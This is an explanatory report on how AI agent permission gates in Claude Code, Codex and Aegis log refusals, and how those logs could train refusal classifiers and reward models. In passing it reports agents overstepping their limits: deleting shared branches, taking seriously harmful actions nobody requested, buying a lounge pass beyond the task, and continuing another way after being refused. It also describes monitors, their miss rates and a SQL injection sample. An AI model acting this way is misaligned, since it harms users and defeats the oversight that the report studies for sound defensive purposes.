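# Separating human judgments from rule-based refusals in AI oversight data

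## What is an oversight log, and how can a request be refused?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model carries out a task by taking actions, such as reading files, running commands or sending messages, and uses the result of each action to choose the next. Some of these actions can destroy or expose data, so developers require checks before the actions are carried out. An oversight log records each action an agent requests and the decision on it. A refusal is any decision that stops a requested action. It may come from a person, a written rule, another AI model, or a check for unusable requests.

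Companies keep such logs mainly to see what their agents are doing. OpenAI (2026) describes how its own staff run the coding agent Codex, and lists investigating security issues and tuning the rollout among the logs' uses. Developers could also train a model on these records, because each one pairs an action with an approval or a refusal. Whether that works depends on what produced each refusal.

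Most of the public detail is about coding agents, which write and run software for a user. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are unusually well documented and are the real cases used below. The checks they use are common. In *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, Wang, Li and Tian (2026) examined 21 agent systems in commercial or public use as of April 2026 and found that 15 ask a person for approval while running and 14 accept written policies.

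### From tool call to decision

A language model only produces text. To act, it writes a tool call, a structured message that names a tool and fills in the tool's inputs. Other software then carries out the operation and returns the result to the conversation, as Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains. For example, a call to Bash, a tool that runs typed commands on a computer, might contain the command `npm test`, which runs a project's tests. The gate is the whole sequence of checks a request goes through before it runs.

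An agent that has fixed a bug might ask to run `git push origin main`, which sends the change to the team's shared copy of the code. In the simplest layout, the gate starts with a format check, which tests whether the call names an existing tool and supplies the inputs that tool needs. It then applies written rules, which are patterns that the user or an employer set in advance. A rule against commands beginning with `git push` would stop the request here, while a rule allowing them would let it run at once.

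If no rule decides a request, it goes to an automated reviewer, a model that approves or refuses actions in place of a person. The reviewer reads the command and some of the preceding conversation, then judges whether the user authorized that kind of action. If the reviewer leaves the request undecided, it appears on a person's screen, and the person answers yes or no. The person therefore sees only requests that the earlier checks left undecided, and never sees pushes that a rule has already stopped.

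### The order of checks in Claude Code and Codex

Real products depart from this layout, chiefly because the automated reviewer tends to replace the person instead of screening requests beforehand.

Anthropic's guide for developers who build on Claude Code sets out six steps:

1. Hooks, which are small programs the developer attaches, run and can deny the call.
2. Deny rules block any call they match.
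3. Ask rules send any call they match for confirmation.
4. The permission mode, a setting for the session, approves some calls and redirects others.
5. Allow rules approve any call they match.
6. Whatever remains goes to the developer's own application, which can put the question to a person.

Deny rules take priority in this order. In an example from Anthropic's page on permissions, a deny rule covering every `aws` command also blocks the commands that a narrower allow rule would have let through.

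The fourth step largely determines whether a person or a model gives the answer. In Manual mode, Claude Code asks the user before most file edits, shell commands and network requests. In auto mode, a second model reviews actions instead. Recent versions start interactive sessions in auto mode unless someone chooses otherwise, according to Anthropic's page on permission modes. Written rules still apply first in auto mode. Read-only actions and edits inside the working directory then run without review, with a few exceptions, and nearly everything else goes to the reviewing model. The user sees a prompt mainly when an ask rule matches, or after the reviewer has blocked three actions in a row or 20 in total.

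Codex's first control is a sandbox, in which the operating system limits which files a command can change and whether it can reach the network. Under the usual settings described in OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex can edit files in its workspace freely but must request approval to edit files elsewhere or use the network. For commands that would run outside the sandbox, OpenAI's *Rules* describes rules with three possible outcomes (allow, prompt or forbid). If several rules match a command, the strictest applies. Approval requests go to the user by default, but the user or an administrator can have them sent to a reviewer agent instead. OpenAI's *Auto-review* explains that this changes who reviews the requests without giving Codex more permissions.

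By default, a command that no rule covers will usually go to a model in an interactive Claude Code session and to a person in Codex. Two logs could therefore both record the same command as "refused" when a person had reviewed only one of the two requests. Wang and colleagues claim that no deployed system trusts a language model alone to decide whether an action is safe. That claim can be defended for these products because rules and sandboxes still surround the reviewing models, but for many requests the model's decision is final.

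### Four sources of refusal

The source of a refusal is the person or mechanism that produced it. A human refusal comes from a person who saw the request and said no. Imagine an agent that is short of disk space and asks to run `rm -rf results/`, which permanently deletes a folder. The user knows that the folder holds the only copy of last week's measurements and selects "No". The decision concerns this command, at this moment, and draws on knowledge that may appear nowhere in the files or the conversation. (How closely people read such prompts is another matter.)

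A rule refusal doesn't require anyone to review the individual request. For example, Anthropic gives a sample configuration that makes Claude Code refuse commands beginning with `git push`, so `git push origin main` fails even if the user would have approved it. A person made that decision earlier, about a whole class of commands. Refusals caused by blanket settings are also rule refusals. Claude Code has a mode for unattended work that denies almost every request it would otherwise ask the user about, and these refusals reflect the setting and the absence of a matching permission.

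Automated reviewers examine individual cases. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an agent whose user had asked it to "clean up old branches" (lines of development in a code repository). The agent listed the branches on the shared server, picked out those matching a pattern and issued a command to delete them. Auto mode would block this because the instruction was vague, the deletion was irreversible, and the user may have meant only the branches on their own machine. To reach that refusal, a model estimates what the user wanted, using criteria that Anthropic and the user have written.

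The last source is a check for malformed requests, which the gate cannot judge because they are invalid, incomplete or lost in transit. An agent might put `npm test` in a field called `cmd` when the tool expects one called `command`. Anthropic's *Troubleshooting tool use* lists invented parameters and values of the wrong type among the faults developers meet. A request can also have the right form and still be invalid. Model Context Protocol's *Input validation errors as tool execution errors*, a design document for a standard that connects models to tools, gives the example of a flight-booking tool that rejects a departure date in the past. The tool makes that check, so the error can arise after every permission check has approved the call.

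A request can also be refused because no verdict arrived, even if the request was sensible. Claude Code denies an action if the connection breaks before the server returns its verdict. Codex also stops an action when the review times out, although OpenAI has the software tell the agent that a timeout alone does not prove the action unsafe.

In most writing about AI, "refusal" usually means a model's own reply declining what a user asked. This report calls that an assistant refusal, and it is different from these four. If a user asks for a program that steals passwords and the model declines, there is no tool call for the gate to examine. In a refusal, the agent has already chosen to act and something else stops the action. The telemetry that Anthropic documents for Claude Code records the two as separate kinds of event, one for permission decisions and one for responses that end in the model's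 own refusal. A developer who searches a log for the word "refusal" could easily collect assistant refusals by mistake.

### Training a model on the log

A refusal classifier is a model trained on past decisions to predict whether an action should be refused. The developer turns each log entry into an example with two parts: a description *x* of the request and its context, and a label *y*, equal to 1 for a refusal and 0 for an approval. The classifier takes in *x* and returns a probability *p*(*x*). Training adjusts it to reduce a penalty, usually the cross-entropy loss:

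loss = −[*y* log *p*(*x*) + (1 − *y*) log(1 − *p*(*x*))]

The penalty is small when the classifier gave a high probability to what actually happened and grows steeply when it gave a low one. If 30 out of 100 indistinguishable requests ended in refusal, the output with the smallest average penalty is 0.3. The developer then picks a threshold above which the classifier blocks an action or passes it to a person, and the result can work in the gate as an automated reviewer. (Anthropic also calls the reviewer in auto mode a "classifier", but Anthropic describes it as a general-purpose model following a long written prompt, which is a different way of building one.)

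A reward model is a model trained on judgments to give a score, which developers then use to train another model. The judgments often come as pairs, in which one action is preferred to another in the same situation. An oversight log can supply such pairs when an agent meets a refusal and then tries something else that goes through. That happens regularly in Codex: Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, report that after a denial the agent finds an acceptable alternative in more than half of cases. The usual way to turn pairs into scores is the Bradley-Terry model, named after two statisticians who published it in 1952. If *r*(*a*) and *r*(*b*) are the scores of two actions, the probability that a judge prefers *a* is

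P(*a* preferred to *b*) = exp(*r*(*a*)) / [exp(*r*(*a*)) + exp(*r*(*b*))] = 1 / [1 + exp(−(*r*(*a*) − *r*(*b*)))]

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point about 73%, and a lead of three points about 95%. Only the difference matters, so adding ten points to every score changes nothing. For each pair in the data, training minimizes −log P(preferred action wins), which raises the preferred action's score relative to the other's. The agent in training then tries out actions, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring actions more frequent. A mistake in the reward model can therefore end up in the agent's own behavior, whereas a mistake in a refusal classifier stays in the gate, where someone can replace the classifier.

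The pairs also assume that the approved action is better than the refused one. People who answered permission prompts judged one request at a time, without comparing two actions. The developer makes that comparison later, when pairing the actions, and it is only as sound as the reason for the refusal. If the first attempt failed because of a misnamed field, and the second was the same command with the field corrected, the pair shows only how to name the field.

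### An example with 10,000 requests

The following numbers are invented. An agent makes 10,000 requests to a gate that has a format check, a set of deny rules and a person at the end, but no automated reviewer.

| Check | Requests received | Refusals | Requests left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format check | 10,000 | 200 | 9,800 |
| Written rules | 9,800 | 300 | 9,500 |
| Person | 9,500 | 285 | 9,215 |

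The log contains 785 refusals, and a person made 285 of them, or 36%. The person refused 3% of the requests they saw, but the refusal rate across the whole log is nearly 8%.

The human share of refusals depends heavily on how the gate works and who is using it. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users accept 93% of permission prompts. If the person in the example refused the other 7%, 665 of the 1,165 refusals (57%) would be human. In an illustrative snapshot of OpenAI's internal use of Codex, which Trębacz and colleagues also scale to 10,000 actions, 9,280 actions stayed inside the sandbox and needed no approval. The automated reviewer handled the other 720 and denied seven, so none of the denials came from a human.

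A developer training a model on the invented log could give all 785 refusals the same label, but that would treat the misnamed field, the push that a rule forbade and the deletion that would have erased a week's measurements as the same kind of mistake. Keeping only the 285 human refusals avoids this but discards rules that somebody presumably wrote for a reason. Either choice determines what a "no" means in the training data, perhaps without anyone noticing.

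## Do real logs say who or what refused?

A developer can separate human refusals from other refusals only if the log records what produced each one. Claude Code and Codex both label every permission decision with a source. But in both products, the labels only loosely match the four sources of refusal, and their meaning has changed between software versions.

This is partly because companies built these logs for other work, such as the security investigations described in OpenAI's *running codex safely*. An investigator with one suspicious case can read the surrounding conversation to work out who decided what, but a developer assembling thousands of training examples has to rely on the source field.

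### The decision event in Claude Code

Claude Code can export its activity through OpenTelemetry, a common standard for sending logs and measurements to a monitoring system. Each permission decision produces an event named `tool_decision`. Anthropic documents these fields, among others:

- `decision` is either "accept" or "reject".
- `source` gives the origin of the decision.
- `tool_name` and `tool_use_id` identify the tool and the individual call.
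- `tool_source` gives the origin of the tool, for example whether it is built in. Despite its name, it carries no information about who decided.
- `tool_parameters` holds details such as the full shell command, but only if someone has switched on detailed logging.

Without detailed logging, a refused `rm -rf results/` and a refused `npm test` look alike, because each appears as a rejected call to Bash.

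The `source` field has six possible values. In an interactive session, where a user sits at the keyboard, they have these meanings:

| Value | Decision | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| `config` | Accept or reject | Settings decided without a prompt, or the permission request itself failed |
| `hook` | Accept or reject | A hook returned the decision |
| `user_permanent` | Accept | The user chose "Yes, and don't ask again", which saves an allow rule |
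| `user_temporary` | Accept | The user chose "Yes" once, or allowed file edits or reads for the rest of the session |
| `user_abort` | Reject | The user dismissed the prompt without answering |
| `user_reject` | Reject | The user chose "No" |

In a current interactive session, `user_reject` is a good match for a human refusal. `user_abort` is harder to classify. The user had the prompt on screen and the action didn't run, but they never gave a verdict on the command and may have dismissed the prompt to rephrase the task.

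### How the source gets lost

The broadest value, `config`, covers project settings, the user's own allow and deny rules, an employer's policy, command-line options, the permission mode, approvals given earlier in the session and tools that are inherently safe. Anthropic says the event doesn't indicate which of these applied. An employer's ban on `git push` therefore looks the same in the log as one the user wrote.

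None of the six values stands for an automated reviewer. This gap is serious because recent versions start interactive sessions in auto mode, where a model reviews most risky actions. Anthropic's definitions don't mention this reviewer, but its refusals probably appear as `config`, because that value includes decisions based on the permission mode. If so, `config` mixes refusals by rules, refusals by a model and requests that failed in transit.

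The value `hook` records the route a decision took, but not who or what made it. Anthropic lists hooks that run a command, call a web address, or use a prompt or an agent, and in the last two a model may be judging the case. A person may also answer through a hook. Codex has a similar feature, and the change history in OpenAI's *Commit Graph* (2026) cites a request for hooks that would let an outside interface relay the decision back to Codex.

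The logged value also depends on the type of session. In an interactive session, a call that matches a deny rule in the user's personal settings produces `config`. The same match produces `user_reject`, even though nobody looked at the request, when developers run Claude Code from a script or build it into their own software with the Agent SDK, Anthropic's programming toolkit.

Saved approvals have the same problem. Suppose a user approves `npm test` permanently, the agent runs it 50 more times, and the user refuses one other command. An interactive session records one `user_permanent`, 50 `config` and one `user_reject`. An SDK session records 51 `user_permanent` and one `user_reject`. Counting only the "user" events gives a refusal rate of 50% for the interactive session and about 2% for the SDK session, even though the user and agent did the same things in both.

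Anthropic changed the labels in version 2.1.216. Earlier versions wrote `user_reject` when the permission request itself failed, for instance because a developer's approval function returned an invalid result or the input stream closed while the request was waiting. Current versions write `config` in those cases. Earlier versions also wrote `user_reject` when someone interrupted an SDK or non-interactive session with a request pending. Current versions write `user_abort`. A company that upgraded partway through a year would record fewer "human" refusals after the upgrade, even if people behaved the same way.

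Logs from Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent for general office tasks, may be ambiguous in the same way. Anthropic's *Monitoring* lists the same six values for Cowork without defining them, and labels Cowork sessions non-interactive. If Cowork follows Claude Code's rules for such sessions, its `user_reject` events include refusals triggered by personal deny rules.

### What selecting `user_reject` would collect

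Keeping every event marked `user_reject`, the obvious way to build a dataset of human refusals, gives results that depend on the session and the version. The invented log of 10,000 requests, which had 285 refusals by a person and 300 by written rules, shows how much they can vary. We assume that all the rules are deny rules in the user's personal settings and that the format check leaves no decision event. We also add 40 permission requests that failed and 25 that the person interrupted.

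| Session and version | `user_reject` events | Share that are human refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Interactive, 2.1.216 or later | 285 | 100% |
| SDK or non-interactive, 2.1.216 or later | 585 | 49% |
| SDK or non-interactive, before 2.1.216 | 650 | 44% |

In the last row, more than half of the supposed human refusals are something else. The contamination also depends on where a rule is stored. If the employer had set the same 300 rules through managed policy, Claude Code would have logged them as `config`, and the second row would contain only the 285 human refusals.

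Even the 49% may be too high, because an SDK application can answer the permission question in code without showing it to anyone. Anthropic defines `user_reject` on the assumption that a user chose "No", but no field records whether the application asked a user.

Restricting the dataset to interactive sessions on version 2.1.216 or later removes most of these errors, but it excludes automated sessions, where agents may attempt different things. The filter also drops people with settled views. A user who has rejected `git push` ten times and then writes a rule against it stops producing `user_reject` events, though their opinion hasn't changed.

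Claude Code's summary count for file edits can be misread in a similar way. Anthropic describes it as recording a "User decision", but its possible sources include `config` and `hook`. A dashboard based on that description would count decisions applied automatically from users' settings as the users' own.

### Recovering part of the source afterwards

Other events can help narrow down what a vague `config` or `hook` label means. Claude Code gives hooks the same `tool_use_id` that it writes in the decision event, so a company that stores its hooks' output can look up what a hook did with a particular call. A separate event records each change of permission mode, which helps show whether auto mode was active. Optional traces, which are timed records of each step, measure how long a call waited for permission. A wait of a few milliseconds makes a human answer very unlikely, but a long wait could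 mean either a slow model or a user who was away.

Rules are harder to recover. From version 2.1.274, Claude Code can export a digest of an employer's managed settings, a short code computed from their contents. Machines with the same digest run the same policy, so the digest works as a version number. It doesn't cover rules in personal or project settings or identify the rule that matched. A developer with the stored commands and the old rule files could find the matching rule by running the rules again.

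The log also doesn't link a refused call to a later attempt at the same thing. All events that follow from one user message share a `prompt.id`, but a refused Bash call and an approved one shortly afterwards with the same ID could be a first try and its replacement, or two unrelated commands. Pairing them to train a reward model would mean guessing what the agent was trying to do.

### The decision event in Codex

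Codex began with a simpler record. In September 2025, OpenAI's *OpenTelemetry events* listed four decisions (`approved`, `approved_for_session`, `denied` and `abort`) and two sources (`config` and `user`). Each event also included the software version, which makes it easier to handle later changes in meaning.

Codex logs used to attribute each approval decision to one of two sources, `user` or `config`. On 19 March 2026, a code change recorded in OpenAI's *codex-otel* (2026) added a third, `automated_reviewer`, for approvals by a model acting as reviewer. Before then, the reviewer's approvals were presumably recorded under `user` or `config`, so older logs may attribute a model's decisions to people. The summary of the change mentions only approvals, so it is unclear how Codex labels the reviewer's denials. OpenAI's *Advanced Configuration* still lists only `config` and `user` as sources,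 so a developer who relied on the manual would not expect the third value.

OpenAI added a much fuller record in April 2026, this time for its own product analytics. According to the OpenAI change history, each automated review now produces an event that records the origin of the approval request, the final status, any reason for failure, the reviewer's assessment and the time taken. The event distinguishes a failure to build the reviewer's prompt from a failure while the reviewer was running. Codex blocks the action in both cases, and OpenAI wanted to tell these blocks apart from real denials.

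For privacy, the event leaves out shell commands, file paths, network addresses and the reviewer's written rationale. An analyst can therefore see that a model denied a request but not what the request was. The event has a field for the reviewed item's identifier, and OpenAI notes that Codex keeps transcripts of review sessions on the user's machine by default. Someone with access to both could in principle join them.

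Network connections have the most informative labels in Codex. According to a list that the contributor mcgrew-oai (2026) posted with a code change, each network decision has four fields: scope, decision, source and reason. The source may be the baseline policy or a separate "decider" that can override it. When the decider lets through a connection that the baseline did not allow, the log shows an allow decision with the reason `not_allowed`. The log therefore records both judgments, whereas a plain "approved" would omit the baseline's.

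Codex also lets a user open a list of recent denials by the automated reviewer and approve one of those exact actions for a single retry. The reviewer receives this approval but can still deny the action if the policy doesn't permit an override. If the denial, the user's approval and the second review were linked, a developer could see where a person and a model disagreed about the same request, which ordinary logs don't show. Without the link, the developer would find only a denial and a later decision, and couldn't tell that a person had objected in between.

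### Aegis: a log that names the rule

*AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026) describes Aegis, an open-source research system that checks tool calls before they run. It works with 14 agent frameworks, so it doesn't depend on a particular agent's own log. The system extracts all the text in a call's inputs, compares it with 22 patterns for attacks and sensitive data, and then applies written policies. It returns one of three results: allow, block or pending. A pending call waits for a person, who sees the tool, its full inputs and the warnings, and has five minutes to respond.

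Its records include the pattern that matched. In the sample record, an agent tries to run a database query with a hidden command to delete a table, and the record gives the decision `block`, the pattern `sql_injection` and the detail "Stacked query: DROP TABLE". Claude Code's `config` would show only that the refusal came from some setting.

Recording the rule's name makes mistaken refusals easier to find. Yuan and colleagues ran 500 harmless calls through Aegis and found six false positives, or 1.2%. All six were legitimate database queries containing an OR condition, which matched one of the injection patterns. Because the records include the pattern's name, a developer could find every refusal it caused and check them together. Without rule names, the developer would have to look for those six among all the justified refusals.

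The paper documents human decisions less thoroughly. It says the audit trail includes review metadata, but the sample records stop at the system's first response. For a pending call, that response contains a link to the approval page but no final verdict. The paper also doesn't specify what happens to a call when the five minutes run out. If Aegis blocks it, the log needs a way to show that nobody answered.

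Aegis also tries to make its log tamper-evident, meaning that later edits leave a trace. It gives each record a hash, a short code that changes if the data behind it changes, and includes the previous record's hash in the calculation:

*H*ₙ = SHA-256(*data*ₙ ‖ *H*ₙ₋₁)

Here SHA-256 is the hash function and ‖ joins two pieces of data. Changing an old record changes its hash, so the hash no longer matches the value used in the next record. Aegis also signs each hash with a cryptographic key.

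The hash protects only what goes into *data*ₙ. In the code printed in the paper, that includes the record's identifier, the agent's identifier, the tool call and the time, but not the decision. Unless the tool-call field contains a copy of the decision, someone could change "block" to "allow" and the hash would still match. For training data, the decision and its source are the fields that most need protecting.

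### The EU's database of moderation decisions

Social media companies face a similar problem on a far larger scale. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to justify decisions such as removing a post, and to report whether a machine made them. These justifications, called statements of reasons, go into a public database run by the European Commission (*Trading nuance for scale?*, 2025).

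The European Commission's *API and Schema* separates three facts that agent logs tend to merge. `source_type` gives the origin of the case, such as a trusted flagger (an organization with official status for reporting illegal content). `automated_detection` records whether software found the content. `automated_decision` records to what extent software made the decision (one option is "partially"). A record can therefore show that software found a post and a person removed it.

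In a summary of six months of data from September 2026, the European Commission counted about 3.8 billion statements from 367 platforms and classed 43% of the decisions, roughly 1.6 billion, as fully automated, with no human involvement. The other 57% includes partly automated decisions, so not all of it can be credited to people. "Partially" could describe a moderator who studied a case with help from software or one who clicked through a queue of recommendations.

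The same summary shows that fields for reasons can be vague. The most frequently reported violation is the catch-all "Other violation of provider's terms and conditions". According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, platforms can add an explanation in their own words, but free text is much harder to compare across billions of records.

Companies also fill in these fields themselves. *The DSA Transparency Database* (2023) compared all 353 million records that the eight largest platforms submitted in the first 100 days with the platforms' own transparency reports. It concluded that the platforms had only partly followed the database's philosophy and structure, and that the structure didn't fully suit what they had to report. Making a field mandatory ensures that it gets filled in, but someone still has to check whether the answer is true. In an agent's gate, the software that applies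 a rule can record the source of a refusal at that moment, so nobody has to classify the case later.

### A minimum record

Six fields would distinguish the sources of refusals. Each already exists somewhere, at least in part, but none of these systems documents all six for every refusal.

| Field | What it should contain | Closest existing example |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Person, written rule, automated reviewer, or check for malformed requests | `automated_reviewer` in Codex |
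| Rule identifier and version | The rule that matched, and the state of the rules at the time | Pattern names in Aegis; settings digest in Claude Code |
| Whether a person saw the request | Yes, no or unknown | `automated_decision` in the EU database |
| Reason | A code from a short list, with optional text | Network decisions in Codex |
| Retry link | The identifier of the earlier request that this one replaces | One-time approval of a denied action in Codex |
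| Software version | The version that wrote the record | `app.version` in Codex |

The third field is needed because it can differ from the first. A request in Aegis can wait five minutes for a reviewer who never opens it. A Claude Code user can see a prompt and dismiss it, and an SDK application can answer in the user's name. The field should also allow "unknown", because an application that receives a decision through a hook may be unable to find out the answer, and requiring a yes or no would then produce false data.

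If a user permanently approves `npm test`, the log should record that decision once, with a person as its source. Each later run should have a rule as its source and an identifier that links to the original decision. The 51 approvals in the earlier example would then count as one human decision in both kinds of session. The same method works for a deny rule that someone saves after refusing a request.

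The software around the agent has to record the link between a refused request and its retry when the second request is made, and even then the link can be uncertain. If Claude Code refuses `git push origin main` and the agent then asks to push to a separate branch, the second request is a safer alternative to the first. If the agent instead edits a file, it may have given up on pushing. The software could ask the agent to name the request it is replacing, but the link would then depend on the agent's own account.

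Apart from free text in the reason field, these fields don't have to contain commands, file paths or messages, so a company can keep them even where privacy rules require it to delete the rest. Training requires that content, but the company can store it separately under tighter access and use a shared identifier, like `tool_use_id` in Claude Code, to join the two when it builds a dataset.

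## What does each kind of refusal reveal about the action?

How strongly a refusal counts as evidence about an action depends on what produced the refusal. A person's judgments are noisy and vary with attention. A written rule produces the same result every time, but that result depends only on the few features its author put into the rule. An automated reviewer makes mistakes at rates that a developer can estimate. A check for malformed requests does not assess the action at all.

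### Refusal rates and likelihood ratios

P(*R* | *a*, *s*) is the probability that source *s* refuses action *a* in its context. For a written rule, this is always 0 or 1, because the rule refuses every request that matches its pattern and no others. For a person, it can be anywhere in between, and the same person may refuse a command in the morning and approve it in the evening. For a format check, it depends on how the agent filled in the request, not on what the action would have done.

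Developers mostly want to know whether a refused action was dangerous, meaning here that it would have caused serious harm the user didn't ask for. The likelihood ratio measures how far a refusal by one source bears on that:

*L* = P(*R* | dangerous, *s*) / P(*R* | safe, *s*)

Under Bayes' rule, a refusal multiplies the odds that an action is dangerous by *L*, the refusal rate for dangerous actions divided by the refusal rate for safe ones. If *L* is 1, the refusal does not change the odds. The largest study of permission prompts measured only the refusal rate for dangerous actions, so *L* cannot be calculated from its results alone.

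### How often people catch a dangerous command

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) describes an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who worked in an environment built for the study rather than on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated but not which behavior the study measured. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and a research vendor recorded the tester's answer. Approving it did no harm, because only the displayed text had changed.

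The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, and the remaining counts follow by subtraction:

| | Person refused | Person approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Auto mode allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

People caught only six commands that auto mode missed, and 110 got past both.

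Testers refused about 17% of the planted commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. Each tester saw only one planted command, so the early and late rates come from different people, and Anthropic doesn't say whether it assigned the timing at random. Other evidence points the same way. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) studied people who review code written by agents, a slower task than answering prompts. Among reviewers who had worked with more than one agent, approval rates rose over time by about nine percentage points for each of three agents, though the sample was small. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers and found that 64% often approved at least one type of agent action without close review.

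Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, puts the decline into a formula for a reviewer's reliability after ℓ requests:

*r*(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − *C*))

The reviewer makes no mistakes up to a capacity *C*, then loses two percentage points of reliability per request until reaching a floor of 20%. In a simulation with *C* = 25, sending every request to the person let 57% of dangerous actions through, compared with 42% when the gate sent only 64% of them. Turan assumed this curve instead of fitting it to data from people, and calls the perfect start optimistic. Anthropic's testers started at 17%. Still, the model shows why interpreting a person's answer requires knowing how many prompts came before it.

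In the August experiment, Anthropic was testing its own product, and it published the result while making that product the default. The testers had no code of their own at risk, which may have made them careless, although knowing about the evaluation may have made them more careful. Since every planted command was dangerous, the experiment can't show how often people or auto mode refuse safe ones. Willison (2026), in a blog post also titled *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, agreed that constant confirmation doesn't produce safe behavior, but noted the 11% that auto mode missed. He also wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's related claims about malicious instructions hidden in content the agent reads.

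Anthropic reports some supporting evidence from real use. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. However, a model graded the sessions, and the two groups of users may have been doing different work.

### How likely is danger after a human refusal?

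In production, Claude Code users refuse 3% of permission prompts, according to the August article. Combining this with the 13.6% catch rate gives a rough estimate of what one human refusal is worth, if we also assume how common dangerous actions are. Suppose the base rate is 0.5%. Among 100,000 prompts:

- 500 actions are dangerous. People refuse 68 of them (13.6%) and approve 432.
- People refuse 3,000 prompts in total, so 2,932 of the refused actions are safe.
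- The chance that a refused action is dangerous is 68 / 3,000, or 2.3%.
- The chance that an approved action is dangerous is 432 / 97,000, or 0.45%.

In symbols, with *D* for a dangerous action:

P(*D* | *R*) = P(*R* | *D*) × P(*D*) / P(*R*) = 0.136 × 0.005 / 0.03 ≈ 0.023

A refusal raises the probability that an action is dangerous by a factor of about 4.5, but nearly 98% of refused actions are still safe. An approval lowers that probability only slightly, from 0.5% to 0.45%.

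The 0.5% base rate is an assumption. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) has the closest published figure. It estimates that 0.8% of agent actions on Anthropic's public API were irreversible, but these include ordinary emails to customers, so the figure doesn't measure danger. With the other two rates fixed, the chance that a refused action is dangerous would be 0.45% at a base rate of 0.1%, and 9% at a base rate of 2%.

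The other two rates also come from different settings. The 13.6% comes from testers in an artificial environment, and the 3% comes from users working on their own projects, who may be better at spotting a command that would hurt them. If these users caught half of all dangerous commands, about 8% of their refusals would concern dangerous actions. Even if they caught every one, only 500 of the 3,000 refusals, or 17%, would. So at this base rate, most human refusals must have another cause.

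### How the prompt and the setting change the reading

Other experiments found much higher catch rates. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), 80 volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe. In one scenario, the user has told an agent to send an auditor only the summary totals. The agent then asks to send `report.csv` to the auditor. The tool and the recipient are both acceptable, but several steps earlier the agent filled the file with raw invoice rows, which someone who sees only the last step can't know.

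Volunteers who saw a conventional prompt refused 45% of unsafe requests, while those who saw the user's original instruction, the file's history and a short statement of the combined effect refused 76%. Most of the improvement came from showing more facts. Organizing the same facts better seemed to help too, but the estimate was too uncertain to rule out no effect.

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked people without a software background to supervise a simulated day of 18 agent actions. Seven went beyond the assigned task, for example by buying an airport lounge pass. Participants who decided on every action refused about 60% of these. Overreach is a milder fault than danger, but the refusal rates can be compared in the same way:

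| Setting | Unwanted actions among requests | Unwanted actions refused | Other actions refused | Ratio *L* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, with the assumptions above | 0.5% (assumed) | 13.6% | 2.9% | 4.6 |
| Hossain and colleagues, conventional prompt | 50% | 45% | 8% | 5.4 |
| Hossain and colleagues, fullest display | 50% | 76% | 14% | 5.4 |
| Yan, every action approved by hand | 39% | 60% | 6% | 10 |

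The catch rate varies more than fivefold, but the ratio varies only about twofold. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, better evidence made people refuse more requests, both safe and unsafe, so a refusal was no stronger a sign of danger than before. The improvement was in the approvals, as people approved 55% of unsafe requests with the conventional prompt and 24% with the fullest display.

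These studies differ in their participants and tasks, so the table can't show why their results differ. It does suggest that experiments full of bad requests overstate the catch rate in production, where bad requests are rare. A log that omits what was on the screen is missing part of what determined the answer. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 incident reports and found that uninformative prompts contributed to 31 of them. For instance, a prompt for `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it permits whatever code the script contains.

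### Why people refuse safe actions

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners about permission requests and then surveyed 115 more. Danger was certainly one reason to refuse. Of the 107 who answered the permission questions, 62% would never grant access to sensitive data and 56% would never grant full administrator rights. But the interviews and related studies also turned up reasons that have little to do with harm:

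- Scope. The action doesn't belong to the task. Two thirds of the respondents were less likely to grant such a request, and one interviewee would probably decline anything that seemed very unrelated.
- Wanting to do it oneself. One interviewee asks the agent why it wants to delete something and, if the reason is good, prefers to do the deletion by hand. The refusal concerns who acts, since the deletion then goes ahead.
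- Taste. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 54% of developers stepped in because the agent had chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach. Only 34% did so because it was about to run a risky or destructive command.
- Timing. Anthropic used a model to classify 500,000 interruptions of Claude Code and attributed 17% to the agent being slow, stuck or excessive.
- A change of plan. In the same sample, 5% of interruptions changed the requirements partway through a task, and 32% supplied missing technical context or corrections.

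The figures for taste, timing and changed plans are for interruptions, which people can make without a prompt on the screen. Answering "No" to a prompt is one way of interrupting, so similar motives probably apply, but the proportions may differ.

Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Anthropic takes the gap as a sign that people examine plans more closely. Another explanation is that a plan changes no files by itself, and rejecting one is a normal way to ask for a better one. Both explanations can be true, and under either one the refusal is mainly about the quality of the proposal. A log with 1,000 permission prompts and 100 plans would contain about 30 refused actions and 39 refused plans, so a developer who combined them would be training mostly on opinions about plans.

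It can also be unclear how much a person meant to refuse. Someone who declines `git push origin main` may object to that branch, or may want nothing to leave the machine yet. After one interviewee refused several requests, the agent stopped asking and continued in a different way. The interviewee couldn't tell whether it was still complying with the refusals. Salerno and colleagues recommend that tools let people distinguish between denying one action and ruling out a whole approach.

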